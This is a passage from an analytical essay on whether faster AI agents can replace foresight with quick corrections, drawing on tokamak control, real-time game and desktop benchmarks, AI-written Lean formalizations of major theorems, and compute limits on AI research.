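The goal horizon can also grow without any increase in the effective horizon. The first plasma in the Chinese tokamak EAST, in September 2006, lasted almost three seconds. On 20 January 2025 the machine held a plasma of 100 million degrees for 1,066 seconds, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) describes as a world record for a mode of operation in which the plasma keeps its heat especially well. Shuai and Chu (2026) still give this as EAST's latest milestone in *EAST建成运行20周年 等离子体运行次数超过16万次*, a September 2026 news report on the machine's twentieth anniversary. The French tokamak WEST kept a plasma going for longer, 1,337 seconds, on 12 February 2025, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's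 *New fusion plasma duration world record*.

EAST's plasmas thus came to last about 350 times as long. An error in the plasma's height grows at the same rate however long the experiment is due to last, so the controller of a twenty-minute plasma need not predict the height any further ahead than the controller of a three-second one. Longer experiments also bring slower problems, such as the gradual heating of the walls, but these leave more time for correction.

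Some events in a plasma still call for foresight. In a tearing instability, the magnetic field lines break and rejoin in a different pattern, which lets heat escape and can end the experiment. Correcting the instability becomes much harder once it has begun. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI controller for the American tokamak DIII-D that estimates the risk in advance and changes the heating and the plasma's shape to avoid it. The model could forecast the instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, about 3,000 times the interval between two of TCV's corrections. In October 2025, Google DeepMind and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would use AI to look for control strategies for SPARC, a larger tokamak that the company is building in Massachusetts.

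Holding a plasma at the right height is about as favourable a task as a fast agent could have. The physicists choose the target position in advance, so the controller can measure its error at any moment. The magnetic sensors register a displacement almost immediately, and the coils are strong enough to reverse it while it is small. Most importantly, the whole delay, including the time the power supplies take to change the current in the coils, is shorter than the error growth time. Heninger's pinball player has nothing like the coils to push the ball back, and a person balancing a very short stick reacts too slowly. The plasma also does not change its behaviour to defeat the controller, as a rival would, and the controller does not face other fast agents that react to it, as a trading program does.

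The physicists who run these machines have a much slower loop. They choose a shape and a heating plan, watch what happens, and change something before the next attempt. Shuai and Chu count more than 160,000 plasma runs at EAST in twenty years, or about 22 a day, whereas TCV's controller makes 160,000 corrections in 16 seconds.

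## Video games and desktop tasks: how quickly AI agents react in 2026

TCV's controller is fast partly because it is small and does all its learning beforehand. By contrast, the AI systems that might pursue a plan lasting months are agents built on large language models. These agents usually reason in writing before each action. The argument from speed depends on such an agent completing its feedback loop sooner than a person would.

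An agent's "speed" can mean at least four things: the clock rate of the chip, the number of words the model produces per second, the time it takes to finish a task, or the time between one action and the next. Only the last is close to the loop time. The leading agents of 2026 take longer between actions than people do, even though machines are millions of times faster than people when measured by clock rate.

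### Clock rates and words per second

Critch's factor of 10 million compares a chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second, with the firing of brain cells. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the researcher Ege Erdil argues that this ratio is misleading because no useful step of thought fits into one tick. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token requires a pass through the whole network. The main operation in a pass is multiplying large matrices, which takes at least 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two such multiplications each, and each one has to wait for the one before:

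100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, an agent generates 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 million clock cycles. The chip can serve many other requests in that time, but this does not help a single agent react sooner, because each token depends on the previous ones.

Erdil equates 50 tokens with about 20 words. A person typing quickly manages about one word a second, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second is about 20 times faster, rather than 10 million times. This comparison ignores quality, and a model with fewer layers writes faster but worse.

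Several readers replied that future machines could be much faster. One, an engineer who works on AI chips, calculated that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than a brain, although it would need some 310,000 times as much silicon. Another expected AIs to do all of a company founder's work 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except when they had to wait for other people. In *llms can be faster* (2025), Gwern similarly argues that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and that specialised chips that already produce text with very little delay give some idea of what a much faster mind would be like.

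Erdil does not deny that AIs can think faster than people, so the disagreement is mostly about hardware that nobody has built yet. His estimate for ordinary hardware has held up. In *Realtime-Bench*, a test of how AI agents cope with a changing environment, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat 64 tokens a second as broadly typical of practical use.

### Desktop tasks: a world that waits

Very little happens on a desktop computer until the user does something, so an agent that stops to think loses only time. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks that agents do with a mouse and keyboard while looking at screenshots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8 per cent and averaged 89.5 seconds per task at low reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. People score about 72 per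 cent on a version of the same test.

Astra needed 5.9 rounds per task on average, so one feedback loop lasted about 15 seconds. The computer's processing took about two of those seconds. By the loop-time formula, an agent that thought instantly would finish at most about seven times faster.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried to shorten the external delay by building a faster connection, which cut the time between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to at most 28 milliseconds. The computer's processing time fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task time rose to 99 seconds. The programs on the desktop still needed a moment to respond, so a screenshot could arrive before the agent's last action had taken effect. In one case Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared, and requested another one 5.8 seconds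 later.

Better foresight did save time. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview went from low to medium effort, it wrote more than twice as much text per task but finished in 268 seconds instead of 492. It stopped repeating actions that did not work, so it needed about 33 steps instead of 56. Astra also saved time by sending several actions at once. At very high effort, it took 127 seconds per task, compared with 183 when the researchers limited it to one action per response, and its score was the same. To send several actions together, an agent must predict how the screen will look after each one. This is fairly easy on a desktop that changes mainly in response to the agent, so here foresight replaces corrections, contrary to the argument that faster corrections can replace foresight.

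### Slowing the game instead of speeding up the agent

A video game keeps running while the player thinks. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small games designed to test whether agents can act in time. In one, the player has to enter a code by clicking the keys of an on-screen keyboard that keeps rotating. The researchers can run each game at normal speed, slow it down, or pause it while the agent thinks. The table shows the percentage of games that Astra passed at the hardest level and how far a game advances during a ten-second decision.

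| Speed of the game | Game time during a ten-second decision | Passed at low effort | Passed at very high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 s | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 s | not reported | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 s | not reported | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 s | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | none | 58% | 75% |

Slowing the game is close to a direct experiment on agent speed, because the model, the games and the rules for passing stay the same and only the pace of the game relative to the agent changes. Comparing two models would be less informative, since the faster one may also be the worse player. For Astra, a game that runs 16 times slower is equivalent to a normal game in which it does everything 16 times faster. Sending an action and receiving the next screenshot usually takes less than 50 milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay that the slowdown offsets is thinking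 time.

The results probably overstate the value of speed in general, because Aggarwal and Welleck tested agents on games that require it. They had AI auditors check each game for shortcuts, such as a repeating movement that would let an agent work out its clicks in advance. Astra also had problems other than speed. It failed a quarter of the games even when they paused for it, and it did clearly worse at a sixty-fourth of normal speed than with a pause, perhaps because some tasks stay difficult as long as anything is moving.

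One of the researchers played 20 of the games for the first time, at normal speed, and passed nine, or 45 per cent. Astra did about as well when the games ran 16 times slower. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, current agents often take more than ten seconds to choose an action. In a game slowed 16 times, ten seconds of thinking equals about 0.6 seconds of play, which is roughly a person's pace. One player and 20 games are limited evidence, but they suggest that Astra plays these games about as well as a person when it can react about as quickly relative to the game's speed.

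### People and agents against the clock

Tang and colleagues compared the two more systematically. They wrote 20 game tasks and 30 tasks on imitation websites, where seats sell out and auctions close while the user is deciding. They tested 12 models and recruited 27 people online, with five people attempting each task.

In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded 72 per cent of the time. The agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, and the best of them succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time. People therefore made three to 13 times as many corrections in the same time. But on the websites, Astra succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time and people 7.3 per cent.

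Tang and colleagues explain the second result by the agents' wider knowledge and their ability to take in detailed instructions quickly, although people could study the instructions for as long as they liked before starting the clock. The set-up may also have helped the agents, which received with each screenshot a list of everything they could click, while people had only the screen. The website tasks required a lot of reading and few split-second reactions, so an agent that reads much faster than a person could act less often without falling behind.

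Pausing again made a large difference. At high effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the environment paused for them, but 14 and 24 per cent respectively when it did not. A judge model sorted 2,326 of the failures by main cause and attributed 19 per cent to thinking for too long. In a game of Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, Gemini ran out of time on its first move. It had ten seconds but took 12.5, and used many of its 1,501 tokens to recheck the same coordinates.

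### More thought, fewer corrections

A model usually decides better when it reasons for longer, but its observation of the world also gets older. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake, where the player steers a snake that never stops moving. A model saw that turning left was safe from the snake's current position and replied in 0.82 seconds. But the snake advanced every 0.67 seconds, so it had already moved on when the command took effect, and the turn led to its death.

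Thinking longer helps an agent only if the improvement in its decision outweighs the harm from changes in the environment in the meantime. More thought therefore tends to help when the environment is paused. Tang and colleagues found that higher effort raised the success of all six models they tested with a pause, but had mixed effects without one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, rose from 42 to 58 per cent with the pause and fell from about 18 to 11 per cent without it. Astra's results show the same pattern. Very high effort beat low effort by 17 percentage points in the paused games, 15 points at a sixty-fourth of normal speed, and one point at full speed.

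*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) counted the corrections an agent gives up by thinking longer. Yu gave three models 36 tasks in League of Legends, an online battle game, with five to 20 minutes for each task. Two experienced players completed all 36, so the tasks were feasible.

| Model and effort | Time per response | Responses per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 7.5 s | 43.9 | 25.0% |
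| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 8.4 s | 37.8 | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 16.7 s | 27.1 | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, low | 2.8 s | 89.8 | 5.6% |

At high effort Astra made 38 per cent fewer responses than at low effort and completed six tasks instead of nine. The three-task difference could easily be due to chance, and Yu warns that changing the effort level does not isolate the effect of delay. In one game at medium effort, Astra took 145 seconds to respond to a screenshot of a fight with monsters. Its character killed one within four seconds and died 12 seconds later. Astra then aimed its click at the place where the fight had been, and the next screenshot showed an inactivity warning at that spot.

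DeepSeek's model responded more than twice as often as Astra but completed far fewer tasks. In a game that Yu examined closely, the DeepSeek model kept clicking in the wrong places and spent many of its turns stuck in the shop. A correction helps only if the agent can tell what is wrong and adjust in the right direction, which is the second premise of the argument from speed.

Pan and colleagues found the reverse ranking when the speed difference was much larger. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that only chooses from a list of options and takes about half a second. Both received a written description of the game, so neither had to interpret images. Sol did better in five of the six types of game when the game paused for it. With the game running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Jev's score is still poor, and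 no model averaged more than 16.6, although ten responded in under a second.

The best amount of thought depends on how fast the situation is changing, and it can vary within a single game. Tang and colleagues point out that a Tetris player has time to compare positions while a piece is high above the stack but has to decide quickly as it comes down. Developers have begun to train models for this. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to adjust the length of its reasoning to both the time pressure and the difficulty of the problem.

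### A fast model in the loop and a slow one behind it

Many designers avoid choosing between speed and planning by using two models. A small one acts immediately, while a large one thinks in the background and passes on its conclusions when they are ready. *ProAct* (2026) lists examples in robotics (Helix), driving (DriveVLM-Dual) and conversation (Talker-Reasoner). *System Switch* (2026) describes AgileThinker, in which the fast part reads the slow part's unfinished reasoning.

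Li and Shi (2026), in *The Latent Bridge*, tested a fast model paired with a slow one on seven Atari games. The fast model chose an action about 15 times a second, and the slow model produced advice about once a second. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to plan a route while dodging ghosts, the fast model scored 273 points alone, 401 with written advice, and 628 when the slow model's internal signals went directly into it. In River Raid, a shooting game, it scored 994 alone, 639 with written advice, and 566 with the internal signals. Li and Shi conclude that the slow model is worth having only in games where reasoning adds more than quick reaction does, and that the choice of game matters more than how the two models communicate.

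The slow model can also do its work before the game starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures, try out alternatives in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. One instruction was to release the jump button in Mario before trying to jump again. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from GPT-6.1-sol during play. The same instructions raised another fast model's score from 12.2 to 25.1.

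Astra did something similar for itself when Aggarwal and Welleck allowed it to write and run programs, and it passed 31 per cent of the games at normal speed, up from 9 per cent. For the rotating keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, so Astra had to decide what the script should do but didn't have to react that quickly itself.

These methods let an agent react quickly without speeding up its reasoning, much as TCV's network learned in a simulator what to do in a plasma. But they bring back some need for foresight, because the slow model must anticipate the kinds of situation that the fast part will meet, though not the exact course of the game. Aggarwal and Welleck note that such scripts are hard to write when the agent cannot prepare for what it will see. Sol's method also needs games that it can reset and replay, and Pan and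 colleagues acknowledge that many real situations do not allow this.

### Where present agents are fast

A 2026 agent's speed factor depends on how long a person would need for the same piece of thinking. Gemini lost its move in Gomoku after spending 12.5 seconds generating 1,501 tokens, which is about 600 words at Erdil's conversion rate. A quick typist would need ten minutes to write that much, so Gemini was nearly 50 times faster. But a person doesn't write 600 words to choose a first move in Gomoku, so Gemini still ran out of time.

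An agent that reasons in text is much faster than people when a decision requires a lot of reading or writing, but slower when a glance is enough. Small models such as Jev can react faster than people, but so far they play badly without a slower model's help. The leading agents therefore lack split-second reactions, but they have the speed that matters in a software project, which changes over hours and so barely changes during the ten seconds an agent needs for a decision.

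## Machine-checked mathematics: long projects with quick, exact feedback

Machine-checked mathematics suits the argument from speed better than any other kind of long project. Unlike a software project, which changes slowly compared with an agent's decisions, a theorem does not change at all. An agent can therefore think about a proof for as long as it likes without its information going out of date. It can also learn within minutes whether a step is correct.

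Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Proofs written for people skip steps that readers can fill in. Rewriting such a proof in Lean, with every step included, is called formalization. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics and from results it has already accepted.

Suppose an agent wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, is even. It has to supply a whole number whose double is 2*m* + 2*n*. If it proposes *m* × *n*, Lean rejects the proof and displays the equation that remains unproved, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn*. The agent then tries *m* + *n*, and Lean accepts the proof. In each round of this feedback loop, the agent proposes a step, runs the checker, reads any error and revises.

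### Splitting a proof among agents

Mathematicians build a very large proof by splitting the theorem into lemmas, smaller results from which it follows, and splitting those again until each piece is manageable. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets many agents do this together. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming that certain unproved lemmas are true. Each lemma then becomes a task that any agent can take, and the platform marks the theorem as proved once agents have proved all the lemmas.

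This arrangement also shortens the external delay. In an ordinary Lean library, changing one file forces the computer to recheck every file that depends on it. Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, so an agent that revises a proof has to recheck only that proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. According to Anthropic, experts had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles then spent a year trying to repair it. So one round of feedback on a paper proof can take months.

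In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model formalized a simplified version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

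That document and Anthropic's announcement of the proof give enough detail to estimate the loop time. A complete check of the finished proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, or about 69 seconds of one core's time per theorem. The agents generated about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. Generating 200,000 tokens takes about 52 minutes at 64 tokens a second, the speed that Tang and colleagues treat as typical. If an agent needed ten attempts per theorem, each loop consisted of about five minutes of thinking and one minute of checking. Instant thinking would make that loop at most about 5.5 times faster.

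The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving one major theorem, and they finished that evening. They estimated weeks for another step that took two hours and 16 minutes. They also underestimated one lemma, allowing a few days for it when its proof depended on a result they expected to take months. These errors didn't stop the project, because the agents could revise the plan as soon as they knew more.

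Choosing lemmas needed more foresight than proving them. An agent that builds on an unproved lemma is predicting that the lemma is true, and may not learn whether it is until somebody tries to prove it. Other agents therefore usually checked statements before anyone worked on them. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and by 12:54 p.m. had proved the whole branch that depended on it. The effective horizon was a few minutes for a single step and perhaps a few hours for a choice of lemma, compared with a goal horizon of 11 days.

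But the agents followed an exposition that three mathematicians had published in 1995, so people had already done most of the long-range planning.

### The human project

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to formalize the theorem with human contributors. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) describes it as a five-year project, and its funding runs from October 2024 to September 2029. Eleven days is less than a hundredth of that time, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much faster the agents were.

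The two projects have different aims. In its funded phase, Buzzard's project plans only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, which it assumes for now. But its members write code for other mathematicians to reuse, and people review every change. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, explains that they are also formalizing a more modern proof. The agents benefited from the human work, adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one on a special case of the theorem.

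A completed human project gives a better comparison. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that 15 people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important result in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A team mostly from Tsinghua University used AI to formalize it and three other theorems in about seven months, roughly a tenth of the time, although they could learn from the earlier formalization.

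### A longer proof and a new one

The Feit–Thompson theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The original proof of the classification fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In a 2024 discussion on Lean Zulip, a forum for Lean users, one participant thought it would be hopeless for people to formalize such a long proof.

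Axiom Math used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean. People seem to have been more involved than in the Fermat project. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors and say that the agents started from a blueprint.

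Most of the errors in the published proof were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom had to resolve 34 discrepancies that were more serious. The worst was in the argument for one major theorem, which the final proof establishes in a different way. A long plan can therefore succeed despite mistakes if each one shows up when an agent tries to carry out the step containing it.

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They had no earlier proof to follow, though Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. The proof was written in Lean, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Such cuts are safe because Lean rejects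 any version with a missing step.

### Faster agents, more agents or better feedback

These projects may have gone so quickly because each agent worked faster than a person, because many agents worked at once, or because Lean's feedback was quick and exact. By a rough estimate from the published figures, a single agent writing 64 tokens a second would need about three years to produce the Fermat project's six billion tokens. The whole team finished in 11 days, so together the agents must have written about a hundred times as fast as one agent.

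Most of that factor probably came from parallel work, but Anthropic mentions only dozens of agents, so its internal model may also have generated more than 64 tokens a second. A single agent might also have needed fewer tokens, since about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word.

Anthropic later repeated the project with many more agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team in which one agent led 999 helpers without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

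| | August 2026 | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Tokens written | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Tokens per second, whole team | about 6,300 | about 19,400 |
| Guidance during the run | occasional priorities from a researcher | automatic reminders of the time left |

The repeat was about nine times faster because it needed a third of the tokens and the team wrote them about three times as fast. Faster individual agents explain little of the increase in writing speed, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model writes at most 30 per cent faster than its predecessor. The number of agents rose at least tenfold, so each additional agent contributed much less than each of the first few dozen. Agents in the repeat averaged only about 19 tokens a second, presumably because they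 spent much of their time reading or waiting for Lean or other agents.

The reason the repeat needed so few tokens is less clear. The model was newer, but the agents also started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the August proof. Better planning, less duplication and this head start could each account for much of the reduction.

The Tsinghua team measured a 4.2-fold speedup from parallel work in their system. Its proof network contained 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and agents had to finish each level before starting the next, even an unlimited number of agents could work only about 66 times faster than one. Prove2Me relaxes this limit by letting agents build on unproved lemmas, some of which may be false.

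More agents do not help if they cannot coordinate. Anthropic's first attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, although Lean's feedback had been just as exact before. Chen and colleagues compare an earlier project, in which 30,000 agents wrote 130,000 lines in a week, with one on Prove2Me in which six agents wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days. The six agents also used newer models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons cannot separate the effects of better models from those of better coordination. Separating them would require testing the same model on different platforms.

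No comparable measurement exists for the contribution of Lean's feedback, because none of these projects ran the same agents without a checker. Buzzard's contributors also use Lean, so the checker alone cannot explain why the agents were faster than people. It mainly let the agents work without waiting for anyone to judge their work. If one person working around the clock had spent ten minutes approving each of the 29,511 theorems, the reviews alone would have taken about 205 days. Ten minutes is a low estimate, because the average theorem came with about 440 lines of code.

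### Mistakes that cost only time

When Lean rejects a proof, the agent loses only the time and computing power it spent on the attempt. Like a game-playing program, it can start again from exactly the same position, which an agent in the outside world usually cannot do. Even the failed first attempts at the Fermat proof were of some use, supplying about 7 per cent of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof. In Millner and Heyen's model, distant forecasts have almost no value when the adjustment cost is this low.

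An error such as a false lemma also causes harm only if agents build on it, whereas a plasma keeps drifting towards the wall while its controller does nothing. A theorem stays the same however agents try to prove it, but a rival company would notice a successful strategy and change its behaviour.

### What the checker cannot judge

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem also allowed zero, the statement would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. If they required *n* to be both greater and less than 2, the statement would be true only because no such *n* exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

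Such errors are common. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements were faithful to their intended meaning. On Prove2Me, a person must therefore approve the goal, the definitions it depends on and the main intermediate results before agents start work. An agent that has seen only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares this translation with the original. This review takes human time, but only once per project instead of in every loop.

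The goal of the Fermat project is easy to check because it is one line about whole numbers. The 13 million lines behind it contain many specialised definitions, but a mistake in one of those could not weaken the final result, because the goal does not use them. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in defining any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

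The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug in Lean, since fixed, made a bogus proof of the theorem appear to pass. Anthropic also had its own proof checked by an independent version of Lean's kernel, written in another programming language, which is less likely to have the same faults.

A correct proof may still be of limited use to mathematicians. The Fermat proof of August 2026 has no explanatory comments and proves several famous theorems only in the special cases it needs. When Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean, 19 per cent of the proof files needed individual repair. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. He told Anthropic, however, that such machine-written proofs are now robust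 enough to build on. Length is easy to measure, so agents can reduce it quickly, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. Finding out whether mathematicians can understand a proof and use its ideas elsewhere takes much longer.

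## AI research: experiments limited by computing power

An agent that writes a proof in Lean can usually find out within seconds or minutes whether the proof is correct. A researcher testing whether a new training method improves a language model may have to wait hours, or months if the method needs a full-sized test. Both kinds of work happen entirely on computers, so nothing has to grow or be shipped, but training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, and a company's chips can do only so many per second. AI companies already use agents for much of their research, which provides some evidence of how much fast thinking helps when experiments stay slow.

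### One experiment, step by step

A research loop in this field has four steps. A researcher thinks of a change, such as presenting the training data in a different order, then writes the code, trains a model with the change, and evaluates it against a model trained the usual way. Evaluation takes computer time to run the tests and thought to interpret the scores. The table gives invented times for a small experiment.

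| Step | At human speed | With thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 2 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| Code | 5 hours | 3 minutes |
| Training run | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Evaluation: running the tests | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Evaluation: interpreting the scores | 1 hour | 0.6 minutes |
| Whole loop | 10 hours | 2 hours 5 minutes |

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

speedup = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

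Here *f* is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that work gets. In this experiment, the work that took 80 per cent of the time becomes 100 times faster, so the speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Thinking a million times faster would raise the speedup only to 5, because two hours of computing remain. If the training run lasted 30 days and the thinking still took eight hours, the faster agent would finish only about 1 per cent sooner.

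Chips also limit how many experiments a company can run. Suppose a company has enough chips for 24 experiments a day. It could run ten side by side, each taking ten hours, or run one at a time on all the chips, finishing each in an hour if the work divides perfectly. Both ways complete 24 experiments a day, but running them one at a time lets each build on the one before, so the company gets 24 rounds of correction a day instead of 2.4. A fast agent can think of a new experiment every hour, day and night, which people seldom can, so it benefits from its speed even when the number of experiments is fixed.

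### The multipliers in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that speed up AI research until they surpass people at everything. It measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in five months without AI. The accompanying forecast gives a multiplier of 5 for an AI that matches the best human programmers, 25 for one that matches the best AI researchers, 250 for one far better than those researchers, and 2,000 for general superintelligence.

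The software engineer Steve Newman objects to these figures in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). A very large multiplier requires nearly all the activities that make up research to become much faster. Any that do not will soon take up most of the time, even if they take little today. By Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 250 is possible only if the activities that do not speed up took less than 0.4 per cent of the original time. In the ten-hour experiment, training, testing and everything else that faster thinking does not shorten would have to fit into 2.4 minutes, or 18 seconds for a multiplier of 2,000.

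The scenario makes some allowance for slow steps. At one point, its leading company has the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. The dispute is therefore about how much the slow steps can also be shortened.

Newman's critics reply that researchers would change their experiments. They could run smaller ones. If the model in the table needed a hundredth of the computing power, the two hours of training and testing would become 1.2 minutes, and the fast agent would finish the whole loop in six minutes, 100 times sooner than a person running the original experiment. Researchers could also choose better experiments. An agent that thinks 100 times faster than a person can give an idea the equivalent of 100 hours of human thought in one hour. If this raised the share of experiments that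 succeed from one in ten to three in ten, the same chips would produce three times as many successes. Or researchers could stop a run early and extrapolate from its first results.

### When a small run gives the wrong answer

A small or short run gives an early signal, which helps only if it predicts the result at full size. Such runs could save a lot of computing power. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas and a full-sized run uses 1,000 times as much computing power as a small one. Testing every idea at full size would use as much as a million small runs. The company could instead test all 1,000 ideas on small models, the best 100 on models that need ten times as much computing power, the best ten on models that need 100 times as much, and the winner at full size. Each round uses as much as 1,000 small runs, so the total is equivalent to 4,000 small runs.

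This works if the best idea on a small model is also the best on a large one. It fails if a method's advantage depends on size. For example, suppose a model's error falls with the amount of computing *C*, measured in small runs, as follows:

standard method: error = *C*^(−0.10)

new method: error = 1.2 × *C*^(−0.15)

At the smallest size, the new method's error is 20 per cent higher, so the company would probably drop it in the first round. With ten times the computing power, its error is still 7 per cent higher. The two methods have equal error at about 38 times, and at full size the new method's error is 15 per cent lower.

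A careful researcher would compare how fast the two errors fall and extrapolate. If the measurements are exact, the runs at the two smallest sizes are enough to find the crossing point at 38. If the new method's error at the second size were measured 5 per cent too high, the same calculation would put the crossing point at about 560. The company would then expect little benefit at full size and might not pay for the run. Faster thinking doesn't remove this measurement error. Repeating the runs or adding a larger one would reduce it, but either would take more computing power.

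Some methods may show no benefit until models reach a certain size, which would leave no trend to extrapolate from smaller models. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson raises this possibility in *Updates from METR report* (2026). If much algorithmic progress depends on scale, it might be much slower at a company that could not keep increasing the size of its training runs. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence beyond the arithmetic.

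A researcher who relies on small runs still needs foresight to judge whether the results will hold in larger ones. The effective horizon for a line of code is a few minutes, because a test soon reveals a mistake, but for a choice between training methods it may extend to the end of a full-sized run. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so they can correct some problems by returning to an earlier copy. But if they chose the wrong method at the start, they may have to repeat the whole run.

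### Task length is not elapsed time

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published the best-known measurements of how much of the thinking in a research loop agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. This time horizon measures difficulty, whereas the goal horizon is elapsed time. A model with a time horizon of eight hours may finish an eight-hour task in two hours or fail it in ten minutes.

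On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, where a person would write a little, test it and revise, and they need to look up less. Part of their speed therefore comes from foresight, as it did in Astra's desktop tasks.

Task length also has little to do with the total amount of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many agents could share them. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

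In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

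The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

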